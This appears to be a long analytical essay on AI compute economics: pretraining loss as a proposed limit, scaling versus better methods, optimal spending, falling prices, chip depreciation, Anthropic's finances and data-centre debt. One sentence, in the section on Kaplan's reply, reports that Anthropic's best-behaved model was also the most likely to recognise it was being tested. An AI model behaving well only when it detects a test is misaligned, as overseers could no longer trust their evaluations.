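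The measure sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. Lorica agrees that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But nobody can tell from it which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

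Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the losses alongside each model's score on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which gives somewhat different numbers from the public one:

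| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public, which may favor Claude.

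GPT-4.5 fits Pachocki's proposal worst. It predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. Over longer periods, though, both companies' models with much lower losses have much higher scores. Loss seems to be a good guide to large differences between generations but not to differences within one.

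The other two drawbacks Kaplan lists concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could easily make the loss look worse without making the product worse, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as anyone likes. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. He offers some preliminary evidence that Anthropic's models with stronger pretraining misbehave less in its tests, but the best-behaved of them was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

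Ivanov tried to measure how much of models' improvement a lower loss doesn't explain. He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released from January 2025 to July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's Epoch score from its pretraining loss and release date. The formula predicts that a model released a year later with the same loss will score 6.9 points higher. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (plausibly 35% to 75%) came from something other than a lower loss. The result hardly changed when he measured the loss on web text instead of code. It may not hold for the leading companies' models, which he could not test.

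The relationship between loss and ability has not been constant at OpenAI. When its models' loss began to fall faster in early 2026, progress on the Epoch index did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心's account of the METR analysis by Cotra and Denain. A forecaster who relied on the relationship from earlier years would have expected far more progress in 2026 than the index recorded.

### How much of the gain is due to scale

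A lower loss can come from more compute, better data or a better method, so Ivanov's estimate does not isolate the effect of scale. Researchers usually try to separate these effects by estimating how much less compute a given level of ability takes each year. In the figures Ord uses, training compute grew fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, so methods supplied a little over 40% of the combined growth. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold saving a year, which would raise the share from methods to about 60%. Its range of twofold to fiftyfold would put that share between a third and three-quarters.

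A direct comparison gives a smaller figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on the 57-subject exam. Epoch AI calculates from this that the compute needed fell two- to fivefold a year.

For the newest models, the evidence points more strongly towards methods. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. That is under five times Ord's figure for GPT-4. If training runs had kept growing fourfold a year, they would have been about 160 times as large as GPT-4's by November 2026. Kaplan says that recent gains have come mostly from better algorithms, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without a single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

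However, the size of a single training run understates how much compute went into the result. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. When a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the large model. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

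Some methods also help little without scale. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing at the measured rate, it would exceed 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 used. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. But if it is even partly right, much of what researchers have counted as progress in methods came from using a few good designs at ever larger sizes, and the contributions of methods and scale cannot be fully separated.

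## How a buyer should decide how much to spend

For most conventional software, the rule is to meet the requirement at the lowest cost. A firm buying hardware for its payroll program, for example, only has to know when the run must finish.

A company that trains neural networks has no such stopping point, because a larger network would probably be a little better. It should keep spending until the return on another dollar has fallen to one dollar. The same rule applies to the payroll firm, but its marginal return drops to zero as soon as the machine is fast enough, so it can skip the calculation. A weather service has to do the calculation even though its program is conventional, because its forecasts keep improving with more compute.

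### A best budget without a ceiling

Suppose every tenfold increase in spending is worth the same amount, v, however much the company has already spent. At a budget of C dollars, one more dollar then adds

v / (C × ln 10)

where ln 10, the natural logarithm of 10, is about 2.30. This equals one dollar when C is v/ln 10, or about 0.43v.

If each tenfold increase in spending is worth $10 billion, the best budget is about $4.3 billion. Going from $430 million to $4.3 billion costs $3.9 billion and brings in $10 billion. The next tenfold increase would also bring in $10 billion, but it would cost $39 billion. In this example, spending more than $4.3 billion would still improve the network, but the improvement would be worth less than it cost.

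The company doesn't need to find the best budget exactly. Spending twice the best budget leaves it about $1.3 billion worse off, and spending half leaves it about $0.8 billion worse off. For larger mistakes, overspending is much worse than underspending. Spending ten times the best budget leaves the company $29 billion worse off, while spending a tenth of it leaves the company $6 billion worse off.

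Better methods do not change the best budget in this case. If each dollar goes ten times as far, the company gains $10 billion of value at any level of spending, but the next dollar adds as much as before.

### Value that grows as a power of spending

The value of a better model may rise much faster than this. A common way to describe such growth is

V = k × C^γ

where V is the value, k sets its overall size and γ sets how fast it grows with spending. If γ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the last, and the best budget is (γk)^(1/(1 − γ)). The table assumes that a budget of $1 billion produces $4 billion of value.

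| γ | Tenfold spending multiplies value by | Best budget | Value at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | $1.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | $336 billion | $419 billion |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | $366 trillion | $406 trillion |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | No limit |

At a γ of 1, every dollar spent brings in four, and only a shortage of money, chips or electricity would limit the company's spending. Above 1, each dollar brings in more than the one before, although a small budget can still lose money. If γ is 1.2 and the first billion dollars produces half a billion dollars of value, the company loses money on any budget below $32 billion and profits above that. Ord noted in a piece for Forethought that such a market would have room for only a few companies, each investing as much as it could.

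The best budget is finite for every γ below 1, but it depends heavily on the exact value of γ. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the budget by about a thousand, to roughly three times the world's yearly output. To find its best budget, a company would have to estimate the value of models that do not yet exist far more precisely than anyone can.

### The case for spending heavily

In *Three Observations*, Altman's case for continued investment depends on value growing "super-exponentially" with intelligence. If each step in intelligence takes ten times the resources and multiplies value by a fixed factor, value grows as spending raised to a power γ. If each step doubles value, γ is only about 0.3. Value must grow tenfold per step for γ to reach 1, where value rises in proportion to spending. Ordinary exponential growth in value is therefore not enough to justify unlimited spending.

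Super-exponential growth means the factor keeps rising, so it eventually passes ten. Altman gives no measurements showing that it has. It also could not stay above ten for long, because no company can earn more than the whole economy produces.

Altman also writes about socioeconomic value, which includes the gains to customers and everyone else. He suggests that AI may turn out like the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. A developer can count only the value that somebody pays it for, so heavy investment could be right for society and still ruin the investors. If the developer captures a tenth of the total, its best budget falls tenfold when value grows with the logarithm of spending, and a hundredfold, from $4 billion to $40 million, with a γ of 0.5.

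In *Bitter Economics*, Martin Casado (2025) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a different argument for spending. He starts from the problem Brooks described, that a software project cannot productively use much more money or staff. Casado says investors in young companies often see too much funding do harm because the companies lacked talent and coordination rather than capital. AI projects can use far more capital with much smaller teams, since most of it goes on data and chips.

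This explains why AI companies can spend so much, but not whether they should. Casado's test is whether there are enough data and chips to solve a problem, and whether the solution is useful enough to recoup the cost. The second condition is the marginal rule in everyday words, and the bitter lesson doesn't settle whether it is met. Casado also calls AI "often a tremendously inefficient way to solve a problem", and expects traditional software to keep most of its markets. Casado's firm invests in technology companies, so it gains if other investors find the optimistic part of the argument persuasive.

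### Competing for first place

So far we have assumed that a model's value depends only on how good it is. If a customer will buy only from the best supplier, the model's value also depends on how good the rivals' models are.

Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth $10 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Jones compared this same lottery with Hex. Each company then does best to spend $2.5 billion. If one adds $100 million, its chance of winning rises by slightly less than one percentage point, which is worth about $98 million. Together they spend half the value of the contract, yet each has the same even chance as if both had spent $1 million. With five companies, each spends $1.6 billion, and the total rises to $8 billion.

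Rivalry can therefore keep spending high after the product has stopped improving much. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a winner-takes-all contest, a company with a vanishingly small lead can take the whole reward. The calculation above assumes a less extreme contest, in which the trailing company still has a good chance of winning.

### Falling prices and the case for waiting

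The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

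The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up, so part of the fall may come from shrinking profit margins instead of better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies whose estimates of the fall range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the task and the method.

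Such rapid declines can make it worth postponing a purchase that would already pay for itself. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a hypothetical in which the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the copy would save a firm $60,000 a year, it would pay for itself in ten months. But if the price is falling 13-fold a year, waiting a month lowers it by about $9,600, while the firm forgoes only $5,000 in savings. The firm does best to wait about three and a half months, until the price reaches roughly $23,000. A firm that would lose $20,000 a month by waiting should buy at once.

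Developers have less to gain from waiting than buyers do. The price of a given score falls largely because developers keep building better models, and a developer that pauses gives up its chance to sell such models while they are new.

Compute itself is not getting steadily cheaper either. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports that short-term rental prices for AI chips had risen more than 40% from their low in February. Google was reportedly paying $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the short-term price. A buyer should expect an answer at today's standard to get cheaper, but a hundred thousand chips may cost more next year.

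### Chips and models that lose their value

A conventional program can run on the same machine until the machine breaks. A developer who buys AI hardware has to earn back its price before newer chips make it uncompetitive, and has to guess when that will happen.

The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of a March 2026 interview, an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour when spread over five years, and rents for $2.00 to $2.40 an hour at short notice. If it earned money for only three years, its cost would rise to about $2.33 an hour, and nearly all the profit would disappear.

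The interviewee, Dylan Patel (no relation to Dwarkesh Patel), runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Old chips have held their value surprisingly well so far. In *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), another summary of the conversation, he argues that an H100 is worth more than it was three years earlier because better models produce more valuable output on the same chip. This depends on a shortage, and buyers would have less reason to pay well for old chips if chip makers caught up with demand.

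Trained models lose their value faster than chips do. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics processor trail the leading models by at most about a year. If a model's price falls 13-fold a year and usage doesn't grow, its total future revenue equals about five months of revenue at the starting rate. Lower prices usually attract more use, so the real figure should be higher. Even so, a developer is probably making a mistake if it expects to recover the cost of a training run over five years, as it might with a factory.

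### Spending in stages

A developer that is unsure of the returns can spend a little first, then decide whether to continue based on the results. Suppose a $100 billion project has a 30% chance of being worth $250 billion and a 70% chance of being worth $20 billion. If the developer commits everything at the start, it loses $11 billion on average. Now suppose spending the first $10 billion reveals which value the project will have. In the good case the developer finishes the project and gains $150 billion, and in the bad case it stops and loses $10 billion. On average it gains $38 billion.

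The chance to stop is worth $49 billion here, enough that staging would still pay if the delay cut the value of success to $125 billion. But staging works only if the first stage helps predict whether the full project will be profitable. A company whose γ is above 1 may lose money at a small scale even though a large project would be profitable, so an early loss could mislead it.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to proceed this way, perhaps in tenfold steps, even if they believe the bitter lesson. It contrasts this with an economic model called GATE, which puts the best investment in AI today at $25 trillion, a result it calls dubious. The essay also estimates how long each scale of investment takes to arrange:

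| What the money pays for | Spending | Time before it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
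| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Larger projects give slower feedback. A company that rents chips can learn within months whether customers want its model, but one that relies on a new chip factory has to commit the money years before it finds out.

The buyer also can't save much by changing its mind later. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. An owner that shuts the data centre down after a year avoids further running costs but has already spent the $38 billion. It may be able to rent the building and chips to someone else, but probably at a low price if it is closing the data centre because demand for AI has fallen.

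Waiting to buy compute lets a company see whether it needs it, but according to the same summary that gives the H100's cost, compute bought at the last minute costs about 50% more. At that markup, reserving early is cheaper only if the chance of needing the compute is above two-thirds, assuming the company can't resell what it doesn't use. Anthropic's caution about buying compute, which Amodei explained by the risk of ruin, was reasonable for a company that was less than two-thirds sure it would grow enough to need it, but became expensive once demand arrived.

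### Training or serving

A developer also has to divide its compute between training better models and running existing ones for customers. Under the same marginal rule, the developer should move compute from one use to the other until the last chip in each earns the same.

The return on training depends on how much work the resulting model will do. Spending an extra $1 billion on training to make a model 10% cheaper to run pays off only if the developer would otherwise spend more than $10 billion running it. A developer with many customers can therefore justify a much larger training budget than one with few, even if the same scaling law applies to both.

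Suppose revenue is proportional to the compute used for serving, and revenue per unit of serving is proportional to the compute used for training raised to the power γ. Revenue is then highest when training gets γ/(1 + γ) of the total compute, which is a fifth if γ is 0.25, a third if it is 0.5 and half if it is 1. Putting all the compute into training would bring in no revenue, whatever the value of γ, because none would be left to serve customers.

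When chips are scarce, training costs more than the buyer pays for the chips. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) puts the cost of computing capacity at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and says that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. If customers are waiting, a company that sets aside a megawatt for training gives up as much as $50 million in sales.

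Developers still reserve a lot of compute for training and research, because today's model will soon be out of date. Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 was for serving, and believes the share has since risen to at least about half. He thinks developers don't want it to rise further, because that would suggest they had run out of training worth paying for. By August 2026, his interview with Dylan Patel described a shift back from serving to research.

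### Whether small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that, under current methods, a company that outspends everyone else won't gain a lasting lead. The paper compares a leading developer, whose spending on a model grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a small one that spends $1,000 on every model. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

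They convert compute into loss with a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^0.155. Both developers start in 2017 with $1,000. Their formula gives these results:

| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Small developer's reducible loss as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
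| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap between their budgets keeps widening. It shrinks because the leader has less and less reducible loss left, while the small developer is still removing a lot. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that no company or country can expect to keep a large advantage simply by having more capital.

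The last column shows how the leader's advantage in usable task length can keep growing while the difference in loss disappears. If errors per step are proportional to the reducible loss, the leader's model makes a seventh as many errors after ten years, so it can do tasks seven times as long with the same success rate. After fifteen years, it can do tasks 19 times as long.

Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier paper, raise this objection themselves. They prove that small budgets always catch up on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score or a win rate. On a measure with no limit, small budgets generally catch up only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly. In chess, the strongest engine may always beat a cheap one, but both win nearly every game against people.

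Another objection is that better methods may not help everyone equally. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more at larger scales, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the better balance between parameters and data that Chinchilla introduced. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. If the small developer's methods improve at that rate instead of 2.8-fold a year, the difference in loss after ten years rises from 0.09 to about 0.25. The small developer still catches up eventually, but much later.

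Researchers may have neglected small training runs because large ones were available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting shortage of compute could lead researchers to find ways to learn more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Measurements of real models support both sides. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80% to 90% of the leading models' performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold at the frontier. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score on a test of general knowledge fell 50-fold among the major developers. Developers with small budgets were catching up to the leaders' earlier performance, while the leaders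 moved ahead by spending more. The data end before the 2026 models that Kaplan credits mainly to better algorithms, so compute may now explain less of the lead.

Small developers' money may also buy less compute. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. *Meek Models* assumes that a fixed budget buys 1.4 times as much compute every year. That assumption would fail if large companies bid up chip prices faster than chip makers improve the chips. The paper's caveats include reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let models learn things that ordinary text does not contain. A leading model could then stay ahead by learning different things, even if all models' losses on the same text converged.

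An investor needs to know how long the lead will last. Two or three years can be enough to recover the cost of a training run if the model earns money quickly, but not to justify a valuation based on decades of high profits.

### The customer with a fixed task

Most buyers of AI never train a model. They choose among the models on sale for the job they need done. Suppose a firm processes a million invoices a year and pays $2 to correct each mistake.

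| Model | Price for the year | Mistakes | Cost of corrections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 | $41,000 |
| Medium | $10,000 | 5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Large | $100,000 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $104,000 |

The firm should buy the medium model. Even a perfect model would save it only $10,000 in corrections, so it should never pay more than $20,000 for one, however much the developer spent on training. For this customer, the benefit of better AI levels off just as it does with payroll software. The firm should again buy the cheapest adequate product, but with AI it has to include the cost of mistakes when comparing prices.

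If prices fall 13-fold a year, the large model will become the best choice after two years. The firm will then get a better model, and its yearly bill will fall from $10,000 to about $600. Any further improvement could save it at most the $4,000 it still spends on corrections.

A model that costs more per hour of computing can cost less for the whole job if it needs fewer hours. Suppose a weak model has no fee but needs two chip-hours for a task, while a strong one needs one chip-hour and adds a $5 fee. At $2 a chip-hour, the weak model costs $4 and the strong one $7. At $20 a chip-hour, the weak model costs $40 and the strong one $25. Dwarkesh Patel uses this effect to argue that more expensive compute would push customers towards the best models and let their developers charge more.

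Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers whose needs differ in the same way as those of the invoice firm and a research laboratory. The first checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this engineer will gradually stop noticing the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second engineer wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep finding uses for a better model.

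Customers whose current needs are fully met may still spend more on AI in total, because lower prices make new jobs worth doing. A firm that used to check one invoice in a hundred for fraud might start checking all of them. Computing has followed this pattern before. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Over the same period, spending on computers rose as a share of the economy.

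## What actual spending shows, and what forecasters make of it

Spending on AI has kept rising even as the cost of getting a given result has fallen. But high spending does not by itself mean the buyers are making money. A company may buy chips because its earlier ones were profitable, because it expects the new ones to be, or because it has cash and can borrow more.

### Training runs and data centres

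AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train in 2012, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so training compute grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which means growth continued at about fourfold a year after GPT-4. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and a run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million.

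The trend became harder to follow in 2026, when most new Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to McCandlish. The size of a training run shows only that someone could pay for it.

Far more money goes into data centres than into any single training run. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, puts the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, and projects over $800 billion for 2026. Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026) lists 2026 plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Some of this spending goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

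Until 2025, the five companies together could cover this spending with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, so they could afford a large bet on AI whether or not it had earned anything yet. In 2026 their capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they now need outside investors who share their expectations for AI.

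### Nvidia's sales

In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Data centre sales made up $107.6 billion of the revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, attributes $60.1 billion of that to the largest cloud companies.

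Nvidia is plainly earning a return on AI, but its revenue is its customers' spending, so its sales can double even if those customers are losing money. Nvidia is also betting on future demand. Its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is more than three years of cost of sales at the latest quarter's rate.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of returns, because customers pay for what its models produce. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports figures from the company's 2 November securities filing. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous three months. In the third quarter of 2025 it had been only $1.4 billion. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company went from an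 operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic mainly blames computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it made an operating profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor guide to the business.

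A company can be profitable overall while losing money on the last dollar it spends, and the rule for the best budget depends on that last dollar. We can roughly estimate the return on it from the accounts. Between the second and third quarters, operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion. Without the $2 billion for donations, expenses rose by about $4.9 billion, so the extra spending roughly paid for itself. But some of that spending went on training models that had not yet earned anything, and some of the extra revenue came from models that Anthropic had trained earlier.

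The filing also discloses commitments to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. About $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Some $213.8 billion of the total either depends on conditions, such as a partner finding finance, or falls under agreements that can still be cancelled before they take effect.

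The amount due in the first year is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The commitments then average about $116 billion a year through the end of 2030. Computing and infrastructure took 58% of revenue in the third quarter. To keep to that share, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times the current rate. That is a modest increase for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but the commitments would be dangerous if growth stopped soon.

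Shareholders expect much more than that. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, and the Associated Press's "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026) put the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

### How much AI OpenAI's researchers use

AI companies are also large users of their own models. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For every eight hours that a person worked, AI agents worked almost 25 hours. In the report's November edition, the median had reached $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports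 a growth rate that cannot last long, because another year of it would take the median to nearly $10 million a day.

The researchers do not pay for this AI use themselves, and it costs OpenAI less than the list price. The figures therefore show how much AI people will use when somebody else pays. Success rates come closer to measuring returns. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI warns that numbers such as lines of code are easy to collect but have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

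An AI laboratory can readily find another use for spare chips, whereas a payroll department would leave spare machines idle. In August, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing allocated to them in one group of training runs fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

### The cost of the buildout

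Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion. About two-thirds pays for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power. He projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 later. This would take about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than the country spent during its booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

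The paper equates the power used by a 200-megawatt campus with that of about 170,000 average American households. At that rate, the 183 gigawatts needed would supply about 156 million households, more than the country has.

These are projections, and developers may never build many of the campuses. The campuses would also need customers. Renting all 183 gigawatts would cost about $1.8 trillion a year at $10 million per megawatt, the lower of the two annual prices Dylan Patel gave for computing capacity. That is about 27 times Anthropic's current revenue.

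The risks that Van Nieuwerburgh names come largely from how companies finance the buildings. A cloud company may lease a data centre from a separate firm that has borrowed heavily to build it. The cloud company's own debt then looks low, but the project depends on one or two tenants, on chips that age quickly, on power arriving on time and on the equipment's value when the lease ends. Guarantees between the companies can also leave outsiders unsure who would bear a loss.

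### Who lends the money

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Anthropic had announced the project in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. A company set up for the purpose uses about $34.5 billion of the debt to buy Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support for the data centres.

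The interest rates reflect what lenders expect. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without its support. If they expected to recover half their money after a default, the extra 2.75 percentage points would cover a default risk of about 5.5% a year. This estimate is rough because holders of the riskier debt also wait longest for repayment.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. That is a reasonable reading of these deals, but the deals depend on a few strong suppliers that profit from the sale. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes another such deal, in which Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of unsold capacity from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. If demand fell, the suppliers would lose sales just as they had to pay on their guarantees.

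The amounts still to be raised are much larger. Fortune's *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion of AI investment worldwide through 2028, half of it from outside sources. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements judged the risks to the financial system to be moderate. But they added that the boom can continue only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations, and that share prices had risen far above what debt prices implied.

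### The telecommunications boom of the 1990s

Investors can lose money even when they are right about demand. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for the internet. Executives and a 1998 US Department of Commerce report repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko examined the data that year and found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over four years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 25,000 and the second by 16.

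Capacity also grew faster than the amount of fibre, because engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand, each with its own signal. Prices collapsed. If traffic doubles in a year while the price of carrying it falls by 60%, revenue drops by a fifth, but the interest on the debt stays the same. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with listed assets of $22.4 billion. A buyer later took a majority stake for $250 million. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, and the people who gained most were those who used the cheap capacity afterwards.

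AI has several of the same features. Better methods get more out of each chip, as extra colours of light did with each fibre, and prices for a given level of performance are falling quickly. Suppliers help finance their customers, as the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel did in the 1990s.

The main difference is that much of the fibre lay unused, while AI chips are scarce. Anthropic pays extra to get them at short notice, and rents for older chips have risen. This scarcity makes overbuilding unlikely at present, but investors can't infer from it whether customers will want the data centres that open in 2029. A crash in AI would also leave less of lasting use, because fibre remains useful for decades, whereas two-thirds of the money in an AI campus goes on equipment that may be out of date in five years.

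### "AI and Compute" and its doubters

Forecasters use the contrast between conventional software and neural networks to predict how much compute developers will use. If neural networks keep improving with more compute, developers will keep buying hardware until they run short of money, power, chips or data. A forecaster can then estimate when developers will reach each limit and use a scaling law to work out what models could do by then.

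Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the growth of compute widely known in "AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI post. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing more than elevenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

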